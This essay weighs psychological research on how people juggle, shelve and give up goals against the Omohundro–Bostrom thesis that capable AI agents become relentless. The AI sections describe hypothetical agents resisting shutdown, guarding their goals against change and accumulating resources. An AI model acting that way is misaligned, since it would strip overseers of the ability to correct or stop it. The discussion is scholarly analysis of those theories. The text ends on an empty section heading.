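# How People Juggle, Protect and Give Up Goals, and What This Implies about Relentless Goal Pursuit in AI Agents

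## Goals, commitment and the claim that capable agents become relentless

In goal pursuit, a person chooses an outcome, works toward it for days or years, and eventually reaches it or stops. Psychologists have studied this process for about a century. Some of the earliest experiments, in the late 1920s, examined how people respond to obstacles, and most of the later work asked how people set goals well and stick to them. Researchers have directly studied how people let goals go only in the past thirty years or so, according to *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of that research by Kappes and Schattke (2022).

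Some theorists argue that a sufficiently capable artificial agent, almost whatever its goal, would tend to protect that goal from change and gather resources to pursue it. People are the capable general agents that researchers have studied longest, and they give up goals all the time. Whether this is evidence against the theorists' argument depends largely on what counts as a goal and what counts as giving one up.

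### Goals, means and commitment

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) defines a goal as a mental representation of a desired future outcome that guides sustained behaviour. It distinguishes the goal from the actions that achieve it and from its utility, meaning how much the person benefits from reaching it.

People have far more wishes than they could ever realize, so they have to choose among them. *Goal Effects on Action and Cognition* (Gollwitzer and Moskowitz, 1996) proposes that they do this by weighing how desirable and how feasible each wish is. Deciding to pursue a wish turns it into a binding goal and brings a feeling of determination or obligation. For example, a woman named Ruth might wish she could speak Portuguese with her partner's parents. The wish becomes a goal in January, when she decides to learn the language. She then signs up for an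 evening class and starts turning down drinks on Tuesdays.

A means is an action or object that serves a goal, such as Ruth's Portuguese class, her phrasebook or her half hour with an app. People can be very flexible about means while staying rigid about the goal itself. Holton and colleagues give the example of a cook whose usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets, and who drives all the way to another shop rather than consider a different recipe. Whether something is a goal or a means also depends on the point of view. Learning Portuguese is Ruth's goal when she picks a class, but a means when she thinks about getting on with her partner's family. A final goal is one that someone holds for its own sake, and the goals that serve it are subgoals.

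Goal commitment is the degree to which a person is bound to a chosen goal and resists reconsidering it. Philosophers describe something very similar, which they call intention. As Holton and colleagues summarize the idea, it takes more contrary evidence to make someone reconsider an intention than it would have taken to stop them from forming it. Suppose Ruth starts a course in January and learns in March that the books cost 200 euros. She would never have started had she known, but now she pays for them. Researchers detect commitment in a similar way, by comparing how people choose between the same options before and after they have selected a goal.

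Persistence means continuing to act toward a goal. It usually accompanies commitment, but someone can care about a goal for years without acting on it. There are also hints that people can persist without strong commitment. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with more apathetic temperaments stayed too long with a sequence of actions, apparently because they failed to break off at the right moment, which is hard to attribute to excessive commitment. People show persistence bias when they stay with a goal after an optimal decision rule would have led them to switch.

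### The ways a goal can end

Suppose Ruth does no Portuguese in the second week of May. Someone who watched her only that week would see a closed book, which at least five different histories could explain.

She may have attained the goal. At Easter she talked with her partner's parents for a whole afternoon, which was what she had wanted. Or the goal may have lapsed through neglect. Work got busy in April, and she missed one class and then another without ever deciding to quit. If asked, she would still say she is learning Portuguese.

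She may have shelved the goal, stopping on purpose because she has a professional exam in June and planning to start again in July. People who shelve a goal stop working on it but still intend to return to it. Some psychologists call such goals "frozen". *To let go for now or for good?* (Mayer and Freund, 2025) treats shelving as one way people manage several goals with limited resources.

Or she may have found conversation hard and scaled the goal down to greeting people and ordering dinner, which she can already do. *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment* lists modifying, reprioritising and abandoning a goal as ways people respond to difficulty. Scaling down needs a separate name because a person can lower her standard without caring any less about what she is pursuing.

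Finally, she may have given up the goal, which psychologists call goal disengagement. She has withdrawn both effort and commitment. She has quit the classes and no longer minds much, though an observer can't see that she has stopped minding.

A sixth possibility is that Ruth has the flu and hasn't given up the goal. We can tell these cases apart only by what she is thinking or by what happens in the coming months. Kappes and Schattke raise this problem with many laboratory studies, which infer disengagement from how long people keep at an unsolvable task or how hard they squeeze a hand grip. A drop in effort may mean that someone is no longer committed to a goal, but people also stop working on goals they still care about. After a deadline passes, no effort is possible, though the person may keep caring for years. Kappes and Schattke cite a survey from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in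 which over a quarter of participants had stopped pursuing a goal or were unsure whether they would continue, yet participants said they still cared about their goals.

People rarely seem to give up New Year's resolutions deliberately. In *Goal Disengagement in Everyday Life*, Moshontz and Hoyle (2022) asked 1,201 American adults for up to five resolutions each and followed up after six months and a year. At both points, people had explicitly disengaged from fewer than 7% of the goals, though they had thought about quitting nearly a quarter of them. Much more often, they had taken a break or stopped working on the goal without deciding to quit, so counting every idle resolution as abandoned would give a much higher figure. These findings rely on self-reports, and New Year's resolutions may not be typical of the goals people organize their lives around.

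A goal can also move from one category to another. Kappes and Schattke describe an experiment in which participants shelved one of two competing goals and later got the chance to resume it. Some did, but others had already come to value the shelved goal less and did not resume it.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claim

The claim about artificial agents starts instead from what it would be useful for an agent to do. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), written for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his talk at the conference, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro builds the case around a robot that only plays chess.

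Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software. A better algorithm helps the system for the rest of its existence, but an edit that subtly alters its goal does harm for just as long, judged by the goal it had before the edit. So the system has reason to work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything, and then to protect that goal. His example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion.

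Realistic goals conflict, so if the robot should play both chess and checkers, it needs some way to weigh one against the other. A utility function does this by assigning each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics, which he takes to mean that an agent must act as if it maximized the expected value of such a function or else be open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws when doing so takes few resources.

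Omohundro argues similarly that a chess robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. He also expects it to seek more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. He allows exceptions to the rule that systems preserve their utility functions. A function might refer to its own stored value, or take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting part of it. An agent might also add a desire for retribution to its own function and show this to an opponent as a deterrent.

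Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, puts the idea more carefully. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, for example, but no drive to do it. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, so we can't count on an intelligent agent to reject a goal such as counting grains of sand as pointless.

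Among the convergent aims he puts what he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to it. Bostrom restricts this to final goals. Subgoals are another matter, and he expects an intelligent agent to change them routinely as it learns. He also lists circumstances in which an agent might alter even a final goal:

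- to make itself a trustworthy partner in a deal;
- because others have preferences about what its goals should be;
- because it has preferences of its own about what to value;
- because part of the goal costs more to store or process than it is worth.

He also writes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. People sometimes change their goals knowingly, as when someone who does not especially like children decides to have one and expects to come to love it for its own sake.

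Bostrom illustrates why an agent might keep using resources with the example of one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value. This assumes that using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent. Bostrom adds that agents may often find further accumulation not worthwhile if they compete with others of similar power or lack technology that makes resources easy to acquire.

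### Three meanings of "relentless"

"Relentless" is a loose word for all this, and it can mean at least three things.

"Relentless" can mean never stopping a task. The paperclip checker is relentless in this way, and so is a simple program that prints the digits of pi until somebody edits it, even though the program does nothing to prevent the edit.

Relentlessness can mean never revising a final goal. An agent that is relentless in this sense can still abandon any number of tasks. A chess robot could resign a lost game and drop an opening that does not work, yet still resist any attempt to give it a final goal other than chess. Goal-content integrity concerns this kind of relentlessness.

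Relentlessness can also mean sacrificing everything else to one goal. Holton and colleagues mention Saint Simeon Stylites, who spent 36 years on a pillar in the desert for the sake of spiritual purity. How much someone sacrifices for a goal need not depend on how long they hold it. A student can wreck her health for an exam and have no interest in the subject a month later, while someone else can hold a single ideal for life without ever giving up a night's sleep for it. The worry about AI systems seeking resources concerns this kind of relentlessness, since Omohundro expects such systems to have no built-in concern for whom they hurt.

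An agent is relentless in the full sense if it keeps pursuing a goal and protects that goal from change, no matter what else it has to sacrifice.

### The argument from the human case

The theory has faced philosophical scrutiny before. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, probed it for weaknesses from four different directions. An argument from ordinary human behaviour is simpler than most philosophical objections, and runs like this:

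1. People are capable general agents. They plan years ahead, learn new skills and pursue goals of almost every kind.
2. People drop goals readily. They neglect them, shelve them, scale them down and give them up.
3. An agent that drops its goals readily is not relentless.
4. So there are capable general agents that are not relentless (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If capability required relentlessness, there would be no such agents.
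6. So capability does not require relentlessness (from 4 and 5).

Judging whether the premises hold in the sense the argument needs takes philosophy as well as psychology. Psychologists can test the second premise most directly, but their literature on it seems at first to contradict itself. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025) says that setting goals is only somewhat more common than failing to follow through on them. Yet Holton and colleagues open their review by calling humans "notoriously reluctant to abandon goals", citing runners who finish races despite bad injuries and shoppers who stay put while the next queue moves faster.

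### Reading effect sizes: d and r

Psychologists commonly use one of two numbers to express how readily people give up goals and how stubbornly they hold on to them.

The first, d, measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual gauge of how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. Say that one group of language learners writes down when and where to study and another does not. The planners average 120 minutes a week and the others 100, and within each group the standard deviation is 40 minutes. Then

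d = (120 − 100) / 40 = 0.5.

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average planner studies more than about 58% of non-planners when d is 0.2, 69% when it is 0.5 and 79% when it is 0.8. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Even with a large effect, about 21% of non-planners study more than the average planner.

The second number, r, is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It shows how closely two measurements go together across people, such as how easily they let go of goals and how much stress they report. Zero means no linear relation, and a negative r means that people who score high on one measure tend to score low on the other. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. If scores are bell-shaped and r is 0.3, someone in the upper half on one measure has about a 60% chance of being in the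 upper half on the other. If r is 0.1, the chance is 53%, and it takes a large sample to distinguish that from 50%.

A correlation (r) alone does not show which variable causes the other, or whether a third causes both. A d from an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups is better evidence of a cause. An r of 0.5 is also a much stronger result than a d of 0.5, which corresponds to an r of only about 0.24 when the two groups are equal in size.

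## How goals are linked to means and to one another

Ruth could drop her Portuguese class and keep learning Portuguese. She could also give up Portuguese and keep trying to get on with her partner's parents. How much she has given up depends on what she was using the class or the language for, and whether something else can serve the same purpose.

*A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) treats goals as ideas in memory that follow the same rules as other ideas. Each goal is linked to the means that serve it, and often to other goals. When something brings one idea to mind, activation passes along these links and makes the linked ideas easier to think of. If Ruth sees her phrasebook on the shelf, she may remember that she wants to learn Portuguese, and then that she has a class tonight.

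The stronger the link between a means and a goal, the more effective the means seems. Links can also be negative, so that thinking about one thing makes another harder to think of. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007), a dissertation supervised by Kruglanski, gives the example of someone who sees *Chocolatier* magazine. The magazine may make her want to eat but also remind her of her diet, and to stick to the diet she may have to push the thought of eating aside.

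The network also has levels, with means serving subgoals and subgoals serving higher goals. Someone's commitment to a goal depends on how much she values it and how likely she thinks she is to reach it, and her estimate of that likelihood depends on the means she has. A more surprising claim is that people judge the same means differently depending on what else it is linked to and what else is on their minds.

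### Several means to one goal

Ruth can learn Portuguese from a class, an app or her partner. Having several means to the same goal is called equifinality. Köpetz traces the idea, which is older than goal-systems theory, to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who thought that an unmet goal creates a tension and that different actions can substitute for one another in relieving it. On this view, if the class is full and Ruth still wants to learn, she should turn to the app.

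Having more means to a goal should strengthen commitment to the goal, because it seems easier to reach, but weaken attachment to each of the means, because none is essential any more. *Diluting Identity* (Dugas, 2014) tested whether attachment weakens in this way by treating social groups as means to people's goals. In two of its four studies, people identified less with a group when other groups that served the same goal came readily to mind.

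So if Ruth quits her class without much regret, she may not care much about Portuguese, or she may have many other ways to learn it.

### One means to several goals

Sunday lunch with her partner's parents gives Ruth practice in Portuguese and helps her get to know them. The lunch is a multifinal means, one that serves several goals at once. Multifinal means are attractive because they let people avoid choosing between goals, and Köpetz argues that people look for them, sometimes without noticing.

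She uses this idea to reinterpret an experiment from the 1970s. Wilson and Nisbett asked passersby in a department store to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people strongly preferred those on the right and said they chose them for their quality. Köpetz suggests that they also wanted to get on with their shopping. Americans tend to scan from left to right, so the quickest acceptable choice was the pair they looked at last. She cites a follow-up by Chun and colleagues in which the preference reappeared when participants were short of time and disappeared when they were told to be accurate. *Multifinality in Implicit Choice* (Chun, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues, 2011) later reported five experiments on choices that serve a background goal as well as the conscious one.

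But multifinal means have a drawback, which psychologists call dilution. The more goals a means serves, the less effective it seems for each one. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth. People would expect it to whiten less well than one that only whitens.

The explanation comes from research on memory, where the more links an idea has, the weaker each link tends to be. Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski proposed in 2007 that the strengths of the links from a means to its goals add up to a constant. The theory has no units, but suppose the total is 10 points for every means. The whitening mouthwash would then have a 10-point link to whitening, while the double-purpose one would have a 5-point link to whitening and a 5-point link to preventing cavities.

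Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by strengthening the association between a means and an additional goal. According to Schumpe and colleagues, participants then thought the means was less effective for its original goal. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants listed things they could accomplish in a library, and some also listed two goals they could not accomplish there. Those who listed the impossible goals rated going to the library as more useful. The researchers thought the contrast made the library's link to its real purposes seem more distinctive.

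People may have good reason to expect dilution, since shoppers know that two-purpose gadgets often do each job a bit worse than a specialised tool. That reason doesn't easily explain the experiment that changed only the strength of an association, because a stronger association with one goal doesn't make the means any worse at serving another. The library experiment is less direct evidence of dilution, because it had people think about goals that the means did not serve, rather than adding goals that it did.

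If dilution is real, which means a person prefers should depend on how many goals she has in mind. When Ruth is thinking only about Portuguese, the class looks better than lunch with her partner's parents. When she is also thinking about the family, lunch may look better.

### How a second goal narrows the choice of means

Köpetz reasoned that if people want means that serve all their active goals, a second goal should make them pickier about how they pursue the first. She tested this in three studies at the University of Maryland.

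For one study she approached 38 male students who had come to the student union for lunch. She asked half of them to list three things they still planned to do that day and the other half three things they had already done. All of them then chose the foods they wanted from a list of 20, half of them easy to get at the food court and half hard to get. Students who had listed finished tasks chose an average of 4.44 easy foods and 4.16 hard ones. Those who had listed tasks still ahead of them chose 3.57 easy foods and only 1.57 hard ones. They seem to have wanted a lunch that left time for their other tasks.

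In the next study, the goal was being healthy, and 104 students went through 30 activities such as sleeping well and going to the gym, picking out the ones they did or planned to do. Before each activity, words flashed on the screen for 40 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to read them. Psychologists call this priming, which means exposing people to something that brings a related idea closer to mind. The words concerned one of three other goals, or nothing relevant. Köpetz had chosen these goals because they overlapped with health to different degrees:

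| Goal in the flashed words | Health activities that also served it | Activities chosen, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Being in shape | 29 of 30 | 22.21 |
| Doing well in school | 20 of 30 | 18.45 |
| Drinking alcohol | 0 of 30 | 21.46 |
| None | – | 22.46 |

People became pickier only when the goals partly overlapped. Students primed with being in shape had nothing to rule out, because almost everything that is healthy also keeps a person in shape. Nothing on the list helped with drinking, and Köpetz thinks that students primed with drinking suppressed the drinking goal instead of looking for a compromise. They took slightly longer to recognise words about alcohol after seeing words about health (572 milliseconds) than after neutral words (552 milliseconds), but the difference was only borderline significant. She also concedes that drinking may be less of a goal than a means to getting drunk,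 which would make the comparison with school or fitness unfair.

This result calls for caution because it would be surprising if words that nobody could read changed people's answers so much. Assuming the four groups were the same size, the gap between the school group and the group primed with being in shape has a d of about 1.8, roughly as large as the height difference between men and women.

Köpetz's last study tested what happens when people are highly committed to the focal goal. She gave 43 students who watched their weight and had not yet had lunch a task that contained either words about eating or neutral words. The words about eating made students slightly hungrier, by about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, which she treated as greater commitment to eating. Everyone then chose from ten healthy foods and ten fattening ones. Students who had seen neutral words were still influenced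 by their diets, choosing 3.54 healthy foods and 1.79 fattening ones. The hungrier students chose 3.73 healthy foods and 3.68 fattening ones, so the narrowing had disappeared.

Hungry people may just want more food, so Köpetz tested whether the diet goal had faded by measuring how quickly students recognised words such as "thin" and "calories". The hungrier group took 628 milliseconds after a flashed word about eating and 569 after a neutral one, while the other group showed no significant slowdown. Students who were slower to recognise diet words also chose more foods. This fits her explanation, but the statistical test of the whole chain, from hunger to the fading of the diet goal to food choice, was borderline. Hunger is also an odd stand-in for commitment, because someone can be very hungry without having resolved to do anything.

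*The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on the narrowing of means. Much of the evidence for goal networks has the same form. Köpetz writes in her dissertation that much of the research on goals consisted of priming people and seeing what changed. Several well-known priming effects have since failed to replicate, and a study with twenty-odd people per group can easily miss a real effect or greatly exaggerate one. The lunch study was also small, but it is easier to believe because the students wrote down their own plans. It seems safe to say that people think about their other goals when they choose a means, but it is much less certain that they do so through the activation and suppression proposed in the theory.

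### Means that harm another goal

Ruth's Tuesday class helps her Portuguese but takes an evening away from studying for her exam. This is an example of counterfinality, in which a means that serves one goal harms another. The harm often discourages people from using the means, but Schumpe and colleagues argue that it can also make the means seem more effective.

They derive this from the constant-sum idea. In the 10-point illustration, a means that harms one goal might have a link of −4 to that goal. Its link to the goal it serves could then rise to 14, keeping the total at 10. They think this could help explain why, after Dade County banned phosphate detergents in 1972, Miami residents rated them as better at cleaning than residents of Tampa did, where they were still legal.

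In one of their experiments, 49 students read the label of a mouthwash for preventing sore throats. Half saw the slogan "No burn - still kills the germs", and the other half saw "It burns – but it kills the germs". Students who expected burning also expected the mouthwash to work better. The correlation between the slogan and perceived effectiveness was 0.38 (a d of about 0.8). When Schumpe and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 200 people online, the correlation fell to 0.14 (a d of about 0.3), and people liked the burning mouthwash no more than the mild one and were no keener to buy it.

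A burning mouthwash may also seem stronger because people have learned that disinfectants sting. That would be a sensible inference about the product, and the harm to their comfort would not explain it. Schumpe and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by studying 203 tattooed people, who each named one goal that their tattoos served and another that they harmed, such as getting a job. Independent raters judged how much harming the second goal would help the first. After adjusting for these ratings, people thought their tattoos served the first goal better the more they harmed the second, but only if both goals were very important to them. Across the whole group, harm and perceived effectiveness were barely related.

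Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, found something similar with medicines. In the weeks after the 2009 swine flu outbreak, 262 students read about three medicines, all described as "sufficiently effective". One was cheap and easy to get, one was expensive and hard to get, and the third had no further description. Students thought the expensive medicine was the most effective. Most still chose the cheap one, but they were more likely to choose the expensive one for swine flu than for a common cold. Klein takes this as an effect of commitment to getting well, but it is also reasonable to spend more on treating a more dangerous illness. Of the 90 students who chose the expensive medicine, 14 said they had inferred better quality from its price or scarcity. When Klein asked 65 people about their own goals and means, she found no significant effect on how effective the means seemed.

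To explain extremism, Klein suggests that someone highly committed to a goal suppresses the goals that would normally hold them back, while the sacrifice an extreme act requires makes it look more likely to succeed. People could become relentless in this way, sacrificing everything else to one goal. But her studies of students choosing flu medicine are far removed from suicide bombing, and her evidence that commitment suppresses other goals is much better than her evidence that this suppression makes extreme acts look more effective.

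### Twenty years on

*Goal systems theory* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and Kopetz, 2023) collects thirteen chapters on the theory and its uses, and grew out of a 2021 meeting at the University of Chicago. Many chapters apply the theory to new areas, such as risky behaviour, politics, identity and extremism. Others cover topics that the basic picture of goals and means leaves out, including how motivation changes as people make progress, and how an activity can become so closely fused with its purpose that people enjoy it for its own sake.

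In her chapter *Variety among Means*, Etkin (2023) observes that earlier researchers mostly studied how many means a goal has. She reviews evidence that how different the means are, or seem, also affects people's motivation and how much progress they think they have made. Two Portuguese apps might count as two means, but if they teach in the same way, neither would help a learner if that method stopped working.

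In six experiments summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping*, Shaddy and Fishbach found that people invest less time and money in something when they see it as a step towards another goal than when they see it as a goal in itself. Someone who diets only to run five kilometres in 24 minutes may put less into the diet than someone who wants to eat well for its own sake. People may be quick to drop subgoals partly because they invest less in them.

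Most of this research is still about pairs of goals. Psychologists know little about how three or more goals interact (Kung and Scholer, 2021), so an example with three goals is an extrapolation from what they know about two.

### What happens when Ruth drops something

In March, Ruth has three goals. She wants to get on with her partner's family, to speak Portuguese and to pass her exam in June. She is learning Portuguese mainly for the sake of the family, so it is a subgoal. She has four means:

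| | Family | Portuguese | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday class | – | helps a lot | harms |
| App on the train | – | helps a little | – |
| Sunday lunch with the parents | helps | helps a little | – |
| Practice papers | – | – | helps a lot |

Now the school cancels the class. Ruth has lost her best way of learning Portuguese, but she still has the app and the lunches. With fewer means serving the goal, each should seem more useful for it than before. Her Portuguese will probably improve more slowly, which may weaken her commitment to learning it a little. She still has all three goals, and she gains an evening a week to study for her exam.

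Dropping a means can endanger the goal it serves when no substitute exists. If the class had been her only means of learning Portuguese, she would have to find another. Otherwise she would have no chance of learning it, and her commitment to the goal would probably fall too.

In May, Ruth decides that she will never be any good at Portuguese and gives it up. She deletes the app because it served no other purpose. She keeps going to lunch because it also helps her get on with the family, and it should seem more effective for that now that it has no other purpose. Although she has given up a goal she spent months on, she still has the goal it served, so she may look for something to replace Portuguese, such as learning to cook with her partner's mother.

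If she and her partner split up instead, she would lose much more. She would have no reason to go to the lunches or get on with the family, and she would probably give up Portuguese too, unless she had come to enjoy it for its own sake, so only the exam would be unaffected. When people give up a higher goal, they tend to drop the things that serve it, but they can often replace a lower goal and keep pursuing the higher one.

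Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to protect only its final goals, so Ruth could quit the class, delete the app and give up Portuguese and still act as such an agent might. She would be a counterexample only if she gave up something she wanted for its own sake.

But we couldn't test Bostrom's claim if we defended it by calling every abandoned goal a subgoal. Almost anything Ruth drops could count as a means to being happy, so no behaviour would show that she had given up a final goal. A fairer test is to ask her in January why she wants to learn Portuguese, and to see whether she still pursues the aim she gave by other means after she stops learning it.

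## How people divide effort among several goals

Ruth is free on Tuesday evening and has both a Portuguese test and a professional exam to study for. If she spends the evening on practice papers for the exam, nobody would say she has given up Portuguese. An observer might well say so if she did the same every evening until the test, even though each evening's decision was of the same kind.

### Easing off when things go well

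A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the temperature it is set to and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Carver and Scheier, in *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, describe goal pursuit in a similar way. People compare their present state with the goal, act to shrink the gap and compare again. These feedback loops form a hierarchy, so closing a small gap can also narrow a larger one. When Ruth, who is learning Portuguese, finishes a textbook chapter, she meets one goal and also gets closer to speaking the language as well as she wants to.

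A second loop tracks how fast the gap is closing. Suppose Ruth plans to cover two chapters of Portuguese a week. She feels bad and tries harder if she manages only one, but feels good and eases off if she manages four. Psychologists call this easing off coasting. It makes sense for someone with several goals, because when Ruth is ahead in Portuguese she can spend an evening on her exam. The prediction was still unusual, since one might expect good feelings to make people try harder.

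Thürmer, Scheier and Carver, in *On the mechanics of goal striving*, tested this by giving people two goals and telling some of them that they were making better progress on one than they needed to. Those people then did worse on that goal and better on the other. In the first experiment, this feedback also made people feel better, and the second provided evidence that feeling better caused the shift.

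Critics of the feedback theory, including the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, have pointed out that the easiest way to close a gap is to abandon the goal. If people only wanted to close gaps, they would hardly bother to set goals. Unsworth, Yeo and Beck (2014), in *Multiple Goals*, reply that giving up a goal tends to open a gap higher in the hierarchy. If Ruth dropped Portuguese, she would be further from getting on with her partner's parents. Gaps higher up also explain why people set new goals. This explanation works well for subgoals, but a goal at the top has nothing above it, so something else must keep people from abandoning it.

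Other psychologists have found that good feelings can encourage people to keep going. Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, in *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007), propose that the effect depends on how close someone is to the goal. Far from the goal, people take good feelings as a sign that success is possible, so they try harder. Near it, they take them as a sign that success is safe, so they coast or turn to something else. Bad feelings have the opposite effect. An early setback makes people doubt the whole project, while one near the end makes them hurry.

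In a diary study of people on diets and in two experiments, Louro and colleagues found that the same emotion could have opposite effects depending on how near people were to their goal. According to Unsworth and colleagues, they also found that people tried hardest when they thought their chances were moderate, and tried less when success seemed very unlikely or almost certain.

A sense of progress can even encourage people to do something that undermines the goal. Fishbach and Dhar (2005) asked dieters to mark how far they were from their ideal weight, on a scale that ran to 25 pounds for some and only 5 for others. The same gap of a few pounds looked smaller on the wider scale. Dieters who used that scale felt they had made more progress, and they were more likely to choose a chocolate bar over an apple as a parting gift.

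Someone who coasts only slows down, whereas a dieter who eats chocolate moves backwards. But people don't always treat progress as permission to ease off. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, a study of charitable giving, notes that their response depends on what they infer from their progress. They tend to ease off if they conclude that they have done enough.

### Which goal comes first

Schmidt and DeShon (2007) had participants draw up class schedules for two imaginary colleges. Each college had a queue of students, and participants aimed to clear both before time ran out. They could work on only one schedule at a time, and new students joined unpredictably. According to *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines* by Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, people generally spent more time on the college with the longer queue, but switched to the one with the shorter queue as the deadline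 approached. Schmidt and DeShon also varied the incentives, and people tended to favour a goal that carried a reward.

To explain this pattern, Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010) built the multiple-goal pursuit model, which they set out in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*. At each moment, a person works on whichever goal has the stronger pull:

pull = importance × gap × expected chance of success

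The gap is how much remains to be done. The expected chance of success depends on how much time is left compared with how much the person thinks she needs. In the original version, someone with exactly enough time had an expected chance of zero. Ballard and colleagues later replaced this with an S-shaped curve, which more plausibly gives her a 50% chance.

Suppose one college has eight students waiting, the other has three, and each schedule takes a minute. With 20 minutes left, the person is almost certain to be able to clear either queue, so the pulls are about 8 and 3. With five minutes left, the long queue still needs eight minutes and the short one needs three. On one version of the curve, the chances of clearing them are now about 5% and 88%. The long queue's pull is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and the short queue's is 3 × 0.88 = 2.6, so the person switches to the short queue. A reward raises a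 goal's importance. If it tripled the importance of the short queue, that queue's pull with 20 minutes left would be about 9, compared with 8 for the long queue, and the person would start with the short one.

Schmidt and Dolis (2009) found more direct evidence that expectations matter. Unsworth and colleagues report that participants in that study divided their time about equally if they thought they could reach both goals, and otherwise put more time into the goal they were more likely to reach. This is sensible, since helping whichever goal is behind gives a person a chance of reaching both, while concentrating on the more attainable goal makes her more likely to reach at least one.

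### Two goals with different deadlines

The two colleges shared a deadline, but Ruth's test and her exam are on different days. In the original model, a nearer deadline affects a goal only by making success less likely, so it should make people less inclined to work on that goal. This prediction is odd, because most people who have had a report due in the morning would say the deadline made them more inclined to work on it.

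Ballard and colleagues therefore made two changes. First, they replaced the gap with time pressure, meaning the time a goal requires divided by the time available. Second, they assumed that people discount the future, so that a goal counts for less the further away its deadline is. With the model's constants set to 1 for simplicity, the formulas are:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(time available − time required))

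pull = (time required / time available) × chance of success / (1 + time available)

Suppose Ruth has a test in ten evenings and an exam in twenty. She has six chapters left to learn for the test and thirteen practice papers to do for the exam. Each chapter or paper takes one evening, so she has 19 evenings of work to fit into 20.

On the first evening, the time pressure for Portuguese is 6/10 = 0.6. Ruth has four evenings to spare, so her chance of success is 98%. Multiplying the two and dividing by 11 gives a pull of about 0.054, or 5.4 when multiplied by 100 for readability. The exam has a slightly higher time pressure, 13/20 = 0.65, and a chance of success above 99%, but its deadline is later, so we divide by 21. This gives a pull of only 3.1 on the same scale, so Ruth studies Portuguese.

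| Evenings gone | Portuguese left | Pull | Exam left | Pull | Tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 chapters, 10 evenings | 5.4 | 13 papers, 20 evenings | 3.1 | Portuguese |
| 4 | 2 chapters, 6 evenings | 4.7 | 13 papers, 16 evenings | 4.6 | Portuguese |
| 5 | 1 chapter, 5 evenings | 3.3 | 13 papers, 15 evenings | 4.8 | Exam |
| 6 | 1 chapter, 4 evenings | 4.8 | 12 papers, 14 evenings | 5.0 | Exam |
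| 7 | 1 chapter, 3 evenings | 7.3 | 11 papers, 13 evenings | 5.3 | Portuguese |

After five evenings she has one chapter left, but she switches to the exam because finishing one chapter in five evenings puts her under little pressure. She does two practice papers and then returns to finish the chapter. That leaves twelve evenings for the remaining eleven papers.

Now suppose she catches the flu on the first day and loses six evenings. She has four evenings left for six chapters, so her chance of being ready for the test is only 12%. Portuguese has a pull of 3.6 and the exam 4.5, so she starts on the practice papers. A day later her chance of being ready has fallen to 5%, and the pull of Portuguese never reaches that of the exam. She goes into the test unprepared but finishes all thirteen papers with an evening to spare.

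She does worse if she is ill for only five evenings. She then has five evenings for six chapters and a 27% chance, which is enough to keep Portuguese ahead by 5.4 to 4.8. Every evening she does one chapter and remains one evening short, so her chance stays at 27% while the time pressure keeps rising. She works on Portuguese until the test but finishes only five of the six chapters. That leaves ten evenings for thirteen papers, so she will probably miss both goals. This happens because the formula scores each goal as though she could spend every evening on it. Adding up the work for both goals would have shown that she had to choose.

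The constants are invented, and with different ones Ruth would switch goals on different evenings. But in this model, a person drops a failing goal when her chance of success falls faster than the pressure rises. "Dropping" a goal means only that she keeps choosing the other one. If the teacher postponed the test by five evenings just after Ruth's six-day illness, the pull of Portuguese would jump from 3.6 to 6.4 and she would return to it at once. The formula has no step at which she stops caring about Portuguese, so someone could behave this way while staying fully committed to both goals.

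### Testing the model on crops

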